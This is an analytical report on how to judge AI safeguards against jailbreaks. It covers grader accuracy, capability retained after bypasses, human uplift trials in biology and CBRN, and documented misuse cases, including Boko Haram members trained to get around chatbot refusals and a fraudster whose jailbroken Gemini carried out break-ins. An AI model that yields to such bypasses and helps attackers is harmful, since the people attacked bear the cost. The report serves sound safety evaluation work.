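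The choice of grader can greatly change the measured success rate. *JailMeter* (2026) tested eight graders on the same set of replies, including one that tends to accept any cooperative-sounding answer. That grader caught 98.6% of the real successes, but only 29.1% of the replies it labelled successful were real successes. The published scores imply that about 22% of all the replies were real successes and that this grader would have reported about 75%.

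JADES does much better when measured by agreement with people. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, it matched human labels more closely than five other graders on both datasets. But a detailed answer can also mislead people who don't know the subject.

Wu and colleagues tested graders on 154 replies from an earlier experiment in which models, instead of refusing, gave answers that looked harmful but were meant to be wrong. StrongREJECT passed 95.5% of them as successful bypasses and JADES passed 79.2%. Wu and colleagues' own grader, SEAV, looks up each step on the web but still passed 42.2%. Some of those passes may have been right, since nobody checked separately that every answer was wrong.

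Graders also often miss steps that are in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues took 137 ordinary how-to guides and moved some steps ahead of others they depended on. Of the guides each grader had accepted in their original order, StrongREJECT rejected only 1.5% after the change, JADES 15.8% and SEAV 61%.

Looking up facts does not always solve the problem. When Chu and colleagues added a fact-checker to JADES, its accuracy rose from 85% to 97% on 200 replies to questions with definite answers in Wikipedia. But on Wu and colleagues' deliberately wrong answers, JADES passed 81.8% with a fact-checker, slightly more than without it. Checking a long procedure is harder than looking up a single fact, and an attacker is more likely to need the procedure.

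### Tasks that take several steps

An agent is a model that uses tools such as web search or email to carry out a task. Checking whether an agent finished a task is easier than checking whether a long answer is correct. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 harmful tasks, including fraud and cybercrime, each with a harmless counterpart. The tools are imitations, so no task can hurt anyone. Scores depend mostly on fixed checks, such as whether the agent used the right tools in the right order.

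A single bypass technique cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals from 85.2% to 16.7%, and the model kept almost all of its ability. It scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse and 82% on the harmless versions. GPT-4o lost slightly more, scoring 84.2% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse and 89.9% on the harmless versions.

This is consistent with the results of Nikolić and colleagues, who also found techniques that did little damage. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested only one technique's effect on quality, and they describe their tasks as relatively easy, so an agent could lose some ability and still complete them. The scores also leave out tasks the models still refused, which may have been harder or easier than the rest.

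### Newer models lose less

The best evidence on more recent models comes from Anthropic's own researchers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, they applied 28 jailbreak techniques to five Claude models, using harmless biology and science questions. For each technique, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost 7.7%.

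The results on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, show the trend:

| Model | Accuracy without a bypass | Average accuracy with a bypass | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% |
| Opus 4.6, highest effort | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |

For an attacker, the accuracy a model keeps after a bypass matters more than the share it loses. A bypassed Opus 4.6 did better on these questions than Opus 4.5 did without a bypass. Even if every new model lost the same share of its accuracy, attackers would get better answers as models improved.

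The two studies used different bypass techniques, which may explain why stronger Claude models lost less performance but larger Llama models did not. Many techniques in the Anthropic study disguise the request, and the weaker Claude models often failed to decipher it, a problem that a more capable model can overcome. But if a technique changes the question itself, as PAIR often does, a more capable model will only answer the changed question better. The Llama models may also have been too close in ability to show a trend, since the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions scored 93.9% and 95.1% on school mathematics before any bypass.

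A real attacker's loss may differ from the average. Most of the 28 techniques do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so their effect on quality hardly matters against those defences. One exception, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, succeeded in 92% to 100% of tests on 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model. With this technique, Opus 4.6 at its highest effort lost only 2% of its accuracy. The researchers conclude that developers should not count on bypasses to degrade answers when arguing that a model is safe. That conclusion carries some weight because it comes from Anthropic, which would benefit if the opposite were true.

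All five models in the study came from one company, and Opus 4.6 is older than Fable 5. The trend suggests that today's best models would lose even less, but the study did not test them.

Bypass techniques may reduce a model's performance more on longer tasks. On questions about planning DNA-cloning experiments, Opus 4.6 at its highest effort fell from 97% to 73.2%. The researchers also gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. Nine techniques reduced its score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% on the question-and-answer tasks. They call this result preliminary, partly because they had only roughly adapted the techniques to agents, and a skilled attacker might do better.

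Small losses can add up over a long task. On GPQA Diamond, the bypass reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy from 92.4% to 87.3%. If a task required ten such answers to be correct, each independent of the others, the chance of success would fall from 45% to 26%. A 6% relative loss on each question would become a 43% relative loss on the whole task. In real tasks, the loss would be smaller if the agent could notice and correct mistakes, and larger if one error caused others.

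### Retrying and checking

These tests mostly grade a single attempt, but an attacker can ask again. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that taking the best of five attempts raised GPT-4o's score on harmful tasks from 70.7% to 83.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 65.1% to 79.7%. Some of the gain came from tasks that the models refused on some attempts but not on others.

An attacker could make up for low accuracy by retrying. Llama 3.1 70B had 8.5% accuracy after the bypass that reduced it most. At that rate, ten independent attempts at a question would include at least one correct answer 59% of the time. The attacker would still have to work out which answer was correct. For hacking that may be easy, because the attacker can run the code to see whether it works. In biology it may take a laboratory, materials and weeks of work, and a novice may not understand why an experiment failed. Low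 accuracy is therefore likely to protect better against biological misuse than against cyberattacks.

Accuracy on harmless questions is an imperfect measure of how much a model could help someone cause harm. A model could do well on multiple-choice biology questions and still leave out the practical detail a novice needs, which is a reason to run trials with people. It could also do badly on a test but give an expert the one fact they lack. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training. Researchers could then compare answers from bypassed models with answers from these unrestricted versions on harmful tasks that are easy to check, such as cybersecurity tasks.

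## How much a bypass adds to what an attacker could already do

A correct and usable answer adds nothing if the attacker could have found it just as easily in a library. Capability gain, which many researchers call uplift, is the difference in how well people do a task with and without a model. In the formula for expected harm, this gain is *g* when the help comes from a bypass and *a* when it comes from answers that the model's safeguards allow. The same person can't attempt a task for the first time both with and without help, so researchers usually split people at random into two groups, give the model to only one, and compare the results.

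Evaluators may report the gain as a difference or as a ratio, but expected harm depends on the difference. If a model raises the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, the chance triples, but 10,000 attempts would produce only two more successes on average.

### Choices that change the answer

Most trials recruit novices, because the main worry is that AI will let people do weapons work they could not do before. Definitions of a novice vary. In Amazon's study *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) required at least one college-level course in a relevant science for three of the four weapon types they covered. Reflection AI recruited people with no scientific education for the trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report*.

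Experts need less help, but they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that scientists could use AI to move into neighbouring fields. None of the trials described here gave AI to experts, so their results are a poor guide to what a trained biologist with bad intentions would gain from it.

The usual baseline is the internet without AI, which researchers now have to create artificially. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked every AI tool they knew of for their control group, including the summaries that search engines place above their results. Using this baseline measures what AI adds to the internet. A trial can instead compare one model with another to measure what one model adds to the AI that people already have.

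The choice of task also affects what a trial can show. Written plans are cheap and fairly safe to test, but someone with a plan still has to build the weapon. Laboratory work is closer to building one, although safety limits researchers to harmless stand-ins. The task also has to be neither too easy nor too hard. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, point out that if most of the control group can finish a task, a trial cannot detect a gain even if there is one. A task that almost nobody can finish also hides gains.

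The advantage people get from AI can shrink or grow when they have more time. In a trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, three of five people with ChatGPT completed an experiment on the first attempt, compared with one of five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. But in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), people answering difficult biology questions with AI kept improving on most question sets, while those without it barely changed.

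Finally, someone has to judge the results. Instruments can count living cells or read a DNA sequence, but a person grading a plan has to guess whether it would work. In the Amazon trial, at least two technical experts and two experts on terrorist or criminal operations scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that an automated grader matched human experts on laboratory protocols in preliminary tests. Such a grader would make trials much cheaper, but the paper lists the order of steps among the problems left to address.

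### Trials that ask for a plan

Anthropic has run several trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors. Gupta and colleagues, summarizing earlier trials, report a gain of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. They also describe a trial by the research institute RAND that used models from summer 2023 and found no significant difference. RAND's trial had only 15 teams, so it could have missed a gain, but better models are a likely reason for the later gains.

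The Amazon trial was much larger, with 527 participants planning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used only a search engine, some had an unreleased Amazon model from the start, and some planned without the model and then revised their plans with it the next day. To count as material, a gain had to be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the gain for radiological plans met this threshold. Amazon then added safeguards for that domain, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold when retested.

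Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological planners improved enough to count as a gain. A grader who looked only at the model's answers would have rated the two domains as equally dangerous.

Amazon's strict test can also easily miss smaller gains. A consistent improvement of nine points on a 100-point scale would not count as material, and the correction for testing many measures at once makes statistical significance harder to reach. The finding of "no material uplift" in the other three domains therefore does not rule out smaller uplift.

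The UK AI Security Institute reported a larger effect. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. A fivefold rise could take the chance from 1% to 5% or from 18% to 90%, so the ratio alone isn't enough to estimate how much expected harm AI adds.

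### A trial with a real bypass

All these trials measured what people could do with a model that complied with their requests. Anthropic also tested how much a bypass helps a novice, and it reports the test in an appendix to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes the protections introduced with Opus 4. An expert red-teamer had found a way past a model's safeguards, and Anthropic built a tool that applied this method automatically.

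The 24 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight could use only internet search, eight had an unsafeguarded model, and eight had a safeguarded model plus the bypass tool. The group with the bypass tool did about as well as the internet group. The group with the unsafeguarded model did significantly better than both.

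The safeguards failed the conduct standard because the tool produced virology answers that they should have blocked, but they met the capability form of the outcome standard because those answers helped people no more than a search engine would have.

The unprotected group scored higher than the internet group, while the bypass group did not. This shows that the model could help and that much of the help was lost in the bypass. If the unprotected group had also done no better than the internet group, the task might have been too hard, or the model might have been no help. Anthropic gave the bypass group an extra day because of technical problems at the start, so lack of time is a less likely explanation for its lower scores.

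The trial had only eight people in each group, so it could still have missed a moderate gain from the bypass. It also tested only one bypass, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other bypasses degrade answers as much. The company's later study of bypassed Claude models supports that warning, since the strongest model lost very little accuracy under the best technique. Repeating the trial with a current model and that technique might well give a different result.

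### From the computer to the laboratory

Zhang and colleagues, most of them from Scale AI and SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks that can be done at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI could choose among several leading models of mid-2025. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. The paper's headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison.

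The exception among the eight sets was a long virology task on which people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. Everyone had received the published paper the task was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed most of the advantage, because AI could no longer help by finding the right source. Errors in running the task may also have contributed. If having the paper does explain the result, some of the gain in other trials comes from faster searching, and that gain would be smaller for an attacker who already has the right documents.

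The models often scored higher on their own than novices did while using them. On one set of laboratory-research questions, the best model scored 61% alone, while novices using AI scored 42%. The trial may therefore understate what a more practised user could gain.

The results in the laboratory were much weaker. Hong and colleagues, mostly from the research organisation Active Site, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and about half also had leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

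This difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate to under 2% or raised it to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives some confidence that AI had no large effect. That seems fair for novices using those models, if "large" means roughly a tripling.

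The trial showed signs of a smaller effect. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a gain of that size applied independently to three tasks in a row, the chance of completing all three would rise almost threefold. The number of people who finished the core tasks does not show such a rise, but the trial was too small to rule it out.

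AI users also got further through the work, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so a single early advantage shows up at many steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

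Two smaller laboratory trials provide little further evidence. The Los Alamos trial had only five people in each group, and chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least as favourable to AI as the one observed about a quarter of the time. Anthropic saw no gain from AI in a 2024 pilot with eight people, but the internet-only group did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement.

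The results of the two large trials of 2026 are compatible if AI helps more with knowledge than with physical work, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests. That would be a reason to expect larger gains for cyberattacks, which are carried out entirely on computers, but biology trials can't be used to estimate how large. The models in all three laboratory trials are also well behind those available now.

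### Testing with the safeguards removed

A trial takes months, which a developer deciding whether to release a model may not have. A faster method is to remove the safeguards and test the model's dangerous skills. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI examined whether attackers could retrain it to reach the company's "High" danger level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats.

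In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing. They first trained an open-weight model to almost never refuse, without hurting its general ability, and then trained it further in biology and hacking. It still scored below OpenAI's o3 on almost every test, and o3 itself was below the High level.

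On one set of biological-threat questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the expert score of about 20%. The first result alone might have led someone to conclude that the model knew nothing dangerous. In hacking, the released model never refused, so removing refusals changed nothing, and the extra training improved its scores only slightly.

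Testing only the unprotected model can mislead in the other direction, because it makes a well-defended model look as dangerous as an undefended one with the same skills. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should publish results both with and without safeguards. A related post, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, shows why, using models released in 2024. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70% to 75% on questions about hazardous chemistry, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it scored only 45% on the chemistry questions. Bypassing o1's safeguards would probably have helped an attacker more than bypassing Gemini's, which the compliance rates alone would not have shown.

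Testing a model without its safeguards gives an approximate upper limit on *g*, since a bypassed model is unlikely to help more than one that never refuses. The limit can be too low if testers fail to draw out everything the model can do, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Their study also had no human participants, so it measured the model's skill but not what a person could do with it. Tests of the safeguarded model show how much of that potential help the developer withholds. Anthropic's three-group trial is valuable because it tested both people using an unprotected model and people using a bypassed one.

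### Harm that needs no bypass

An attacker may be able to gain a good deal without any bypass. Someone can split a dangerous project into questions that each look harmless, as the malware developer banned by OpenAI apparently did with pieces of code.

In its safeguards report, Anthropic judges it unlikely that an attacker would gain significant help from seemingly harmless questions, because it designed its classifiers to block such attempts. Its bypass trial could not test this judgment. To measure *a*, the trial would have needed a fourth group using the safeguarded model without a bypass.

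Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and they conclude that safeguards barely hinder misuse. That conclusion is somewhat too strong for the figure. Participants who said nothing about safeguards had not necessarily defeated them, and at least one of the question sets left out explicitly hazardous material, so many questions may never have triggered a safeguard. The study is better evidence that novices can gain a lot from answers that models give without a bypass. Those gains may not carry over to an actual weapons project.

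Participants could also consult several models and compare their answers. Zhang and colleagues cite *Adversaries can misuse combinations of safe models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) and note that a trial of one model at a time does not capture this kind of use. Their own trial did not compare people who had several models with people who had only one, so it cannot show how much the combination added.

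The table uses invented numbers to show what a single-model trial could miss. It gives an attacker's chance of success in two situations. In the first, either of two models is enough for the project. In the second, each model supplies something the other cannot or will not provide.

| Models the attacker can use | Either model is enough | Both models are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 1% |
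| A only | 10% | 1% |
| B only | 10% | 1% |
| A and B | 10% | 10% |

When the attacker needs both models, each developer can test its own model against the internet and correctly report no gain, even though the models together add nine percentage points. Testing with safeguards removed would not reveal this gain, because even an unprotected A adds nothing by itself. The developers would have to test their models together, or at least let participants use any other AI they liked.

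### The moving baseline

When either model alone gives an attacker enough help, how much each one adds depends on the baseline. Model A adds nine percentage points to the attacker's chance of success compared with the internet alone, but nothing if B is already available. Each developer can therefore correctly say that its model adds nothing to what the other provides, even though the attacker is ten times as likely to succeed as before either model existed.

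Reflection used other open models as the baseline when it assessed Beam, an open-weight model from November 2026. In one trial, ten novices with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, an older open-weight model, had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1. Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero.

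Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help. The trial had no internet-only group, so it could not directly measure how much the models added to what novices could do with the internet alone. Still, if nearly everyone scores zero with a model, it cannot have helped most of them much in those five hours. The high scorer's result is harder to interpret because that person may have been unusually able or unusually good at using the model. A developer worried about rare attackers should want to know which.

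Reflection rated Beam's risk as "Limited" in all four categories it assessed, including biological weapons. It defines that rating to mean that the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, however, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models, all of which beat the expert reference score of 31%. Beam may well add little to what the other 12 already offer, but the rating does not measure how much all 13 together add to what an attacker could do without them.

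Wallace and colleagues, who used similar reasoning in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, warn that it could let a series of open releases gradually reach a high or critical level of risk without any one of them making a clear jump. Suppose a developer may release any model that scores less than ten points above the best one available, and each new model scores nine points higher than the last. Five releases in a row would pass, and the fifth would score 45 points above the starting point.

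A fixed baseline prevents this drift. In its safeguards report, Anthropic counts harm relative to a world in which attackers had only the kinds of tools available in 2023, so its measure of what AI has added does not shrink when competitors catch up. But a 2023 baseline increasingly overstates how much harm one company can prevent by blocking a request.

Developers who prefer the current baseline can reply that blocking what is freely available prevents nothing. If one model refuses an attacker, the attacker can download another, while students and vaccine researchers lose a useful answer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts much of this and says that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible. The reply is correct about what one developer's refusal achieves on a given day, provided the alternative is as good and as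 easy to use.

Developers often assume this without checking. According to the same framework, most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines. Free information also can't always replace a model's help. Both groups in the Active Site trial could look up how to grow cells, but the group with AI succeeded about six days sooner. A model that only repeats public knowledge may therefore still help by finding the relevant part and explaining it.

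The reply is much stronger when the alternative is an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the model once people have downloaded it. If the alternative is a closed model, its developer can later tighten the safeguards or ban the attacker.

The reply works badly if every developer follows it. In the example where either model is enough, neither A's developer nor B's lowers the attacker's chance of success by blocking alone. If both block, and the blocks hold, that chance falls from 10% to 1%. A regulator who can bind both companies should therefore compare their models against a world with neither, even though each company is right that acting alone would change nothing. Courts face a similar problem in deciding causation when any one of several suppliers would have been enough.

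Severity scores based on capability gain also need a baseline of what attackers could already do, and a score can fall even when attackers are no less capable. Help with finding the Log4Shell flaw is useless today because defenders can detect it, so attackers are worse off than in 2021. But if a bypass scores lower because other models now offer the same help, attackers can still do as much as before.

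## Finding and counting misuse that causes harm

A trial can estimate how much a model's help might add to an attack, but the harm form of the outcome standard requires evidence that an injury or loss has already happened and a reason to think a model's help contributed to it. That evidence comes mainly from AI developers, incident databases, police and courts, and interviews with people who took part.

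### Where the evidence comes from

Developers can read users' conversations with their models, which show more clearly than any other source whether a safeguard failed and what the model answered. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators find suspicious activity through detection tools, outside partners and public sources, work out what the user was doing, and ban the accounts. But developers can't see what users do elsewhere, or what people do with open-weight models on their own machines. And when a ban succeeds, nobody finds out what the user would have done next.

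Incident databases are useful for finding cases scattered across the press, but the number of entries depends on what journalists cover and how software processes their articles. For example, *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, classes terrorists' use of chatbots as realized harm and calls the AI's role "pivotal". The entry is based on a news article, and an AI system wrote the summary.

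Police can seize devices and obtain chat logs, which the defence can challenge at trial. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, reports at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Police records cover only plotters the authorities identified, and the details can stay secret for a long time. In August 2026, Montreal police arrested a teenager they suspected of planning a school attack and alleged that the teenager might have used AI in the planning. Two months later, the details were still confidential. If police stopped every such plot, the harm form would record no safeguard failures, however much the chatbots had helped.

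Interviews can uncover activity that leaves no public trace. Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement based in Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that they described using AI before, during and after armed operations. The prevailing view had been that jihadists were adopting AI slowly and mostly for propaganda.

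Few researchers could repeat this work. Juelich had studied the group for almost a decade and still needed time to win people's trust, according to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Former fighters may also misremember or exaggerate, and an interviewer usually can't check their accounts against the chat logs.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support their case for urgency with reports that Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

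In Juelich's study, former members of both main Boko Haram factions said that special units put questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots and passed the answers to commanders. The models sometimes refused, but trained users then found ways around the refusals, asked outside trainers for help or switched accounts. One former member said AI's advice had made the group's bombs more powerful. Another said they had learned from it to send 20 fighters where they once sent 200.

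The evidence of bypasses is fairly strong, since members of rival factions described similar training. The only evidence of capability gain is testimony. HSToday notes that the study does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities, or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. The group's attacks cause harm, but nobody knows how much of it is due to AI.

Some of these limits disappear when others summarise the research. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, quotes Juelich as writing that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards". ICCT's summary says the study shows how easily terrorist groups can bypass "all guardrails". The same article says that a third of the 27 models tested by Tech Against Terrorism, a group that tracks extremist use of technology, gave helpful answers. The group's announcement says that about a third of the *responses* were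 helpful, which could be true even if nearly every model gave some helpful ones.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not name the Russian cybercriminals, so the report about them is harder to trace. Two published investigations fit, but each concerns one Russian-speaking man or online persona rather than a gang.

Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a fraudster who posed as an American patriot on Telegram. The security company could study his work because he accidentally exposed his files. He had jailbroken Google's Gemini, which then wrote posts, set up servers and suggested likely variants of victims' passwords. He broke into 29 website administrator accounts and at least one company, and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallets. His planned token fraud collapsed before it earned much.

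This case is the clearest because investigators found the bypass, the model's work and the victims. But Trend Micro overstates AI's role by listing the channel's 17,000 subscribers among the results of the jailbreak. The channel opened in February 2021, more than four years before he began using AI. The wallet theft may not have needed AI either, since he also sent subscribers a fake wallet program that gave him control of their computers.

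The other candidate is a seller called Trim. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* reports that he posted a guide to bypassing Claude Opus on a Russian-language forum on 31 March. By 21 June he was selling a hacking tool built on those bypasses. This shows that bypasses had entered criminal trade, but not that the tool had harmed anyone.

A third investigation, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), also concerns Russian-speaking criminals but is separate from these two. It is the malware case described earlier, which was not a jailbreak because the models supplied only pieces of code with legitimate uses.

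Serious harm can also follow when the model contributes very little. DW reports that in May 2025 a 16-year-old stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, after writing a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. Help with a manifesto does not make a knife attack easier to carry out, and nothing in DW's account suggests that he had to bypass any safeguards.

The two standards, and the two forms of the outcome standard, would judge these cases differently:

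| Case | Conduct standard | Outcome standard, capability form | Outcome standard, harm form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boko Haram | Failed | Probably failed, if the testimony is right | Unproven |
| Telegram fraudster | Failed | Probably failed | Failed |
| Trim's hacking tool | Failed | Unproven | No known victim |
| Pirkkala stabbing | No known bypass | No known gain | Harm, but no known bypass |

### Why the numbers are hard to interpret

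Even the fraudster's 29 break-ins might have happened without Gemini. Criminals have long guessed passwords from ordinary word lists, and Trend Micro did not test how many of the accounts such a list would have opened. Boko Haram might also have adapted without AI. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* mentions the internet and foreign and local expertise alongside AI. The fighter who credited AI with the move to smaller units also said that 60 of the 200 fighters had died in an earlier attack, and those losses might have led the group to make the same change.

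A simple calculation shows why examining one case at a time rarely settles this. Let *q* be an attacker's chance of success without the model and *g* the amount the model adds. If help never makes an attack fail that would otherwise have succeeded, the share of successful attacks that are due to the help is

g / (q + g)

If *q* is 10% and *g* is 5%, a third of the successes would not have happened without the model. It may be impossible to tell from an individual attack whether it belongs to that third. Researchers would have to compare many attackers who had the model's help with similar attackers who did not, but attackers do not volunteer for such studies.

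The effect is even harder to spot if AI mainly makes attacks cheaper. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes Anthropic's September 2026 report under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones." Cheaper attacks raise N, the number of attackers or attempts, and each attack may look like any other.

Counts of misuse also usually lack a denominator. Anthropic analysed 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because investigators had enough detail to study the attackers' techniques. It found that attackers were using AI in later and more complex stages of their operations. The selection could exaggerate this pattern, because attackers who do more with a model probably leave more detail to study.

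A change in the number of bans is just as ambiguous. Suppose that 2,000 people misuse a model one year and the developer catches 20% of them. The next year only 1,600 do, but the developer catches 50%. Bans double from 400 to 800 while misuse falls by a fifth, so a regulator who saw only the bans would wrongly conclude that misuse had risen.

Harm data are also old by the time anyone can use them. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes how foreign trainers taught Boko Haram commanders to use AI between 2023 and 2025. The study draws on interviews from summer 2025 and early 2026 and was published in July 2026. It does not assess whether the group's methods would work against the latest safeguards. Anthropic's September report has a similar but shorter lag. Only one of its cases, in which someone copied a model's abilities, involved the company's strongest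 models, Fable and Mythos. This could mean that their safeguards work better, or that misuse of newer models has not yet come to light.

The companies that hold the logs choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable operations that the company disrupted and does not present them as typical. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate how severe jailbreaks are, because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. They also cite legal scholars' warning that a record of known risks could help people who later sue. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he knows the problem first-hand, but his organisation might also gain from more outside testing.

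The selection can also make misuse look worse, because a dramatic case in which the company caught the attacker is better publicity than many routine frauds. Published cases can therefore show that a kind of misuse exists, but not how common it is.

### Why rare catastrophes defeat the harm form

Despite these problems, judging safeguards by the harm that misuse causes can be useful for fraud and ordinary hacking, where there are many victims and better records could reveal trends. It is less useful for a catastrophe that people expect once in decades, because even perfect records would contain almost no cases.

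Suppose that an event has the same chance *p* of happening in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound is

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a harm has not occurred in n years, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n per year. Suppose people fear a harm that would occur once in 50 years, a 2% chance each year. After three years without one, the upper bound is once a year. The approximation is poor for so few years, but the exact calculation gives much the same answer, a 63% chance in any one year. Three years without the harm therefore cannot rule out a rate about fifty times the one people feared. Lowering the bound to 2%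 would take about 150 years without the harm.

A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that safeguards are good. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the safeguards are good, with a catastrophe every 500 years on average, or bad, with one every five years. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is 0.8³, or 51%, if the safeguards are bad, and over 99% if they are good. After three such years, the probability that the safeguards are bad should fall from 50% to 34%, which is hardly enough to justify being less careful.

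Counting attempts instead of years helps less than it seems to. If 300 attempts in those three years all fail, the upper bound on the chance of success per attempt is 1%. At 100 attempts a year, that still allows an average of up to one success a year, the same bound as before.

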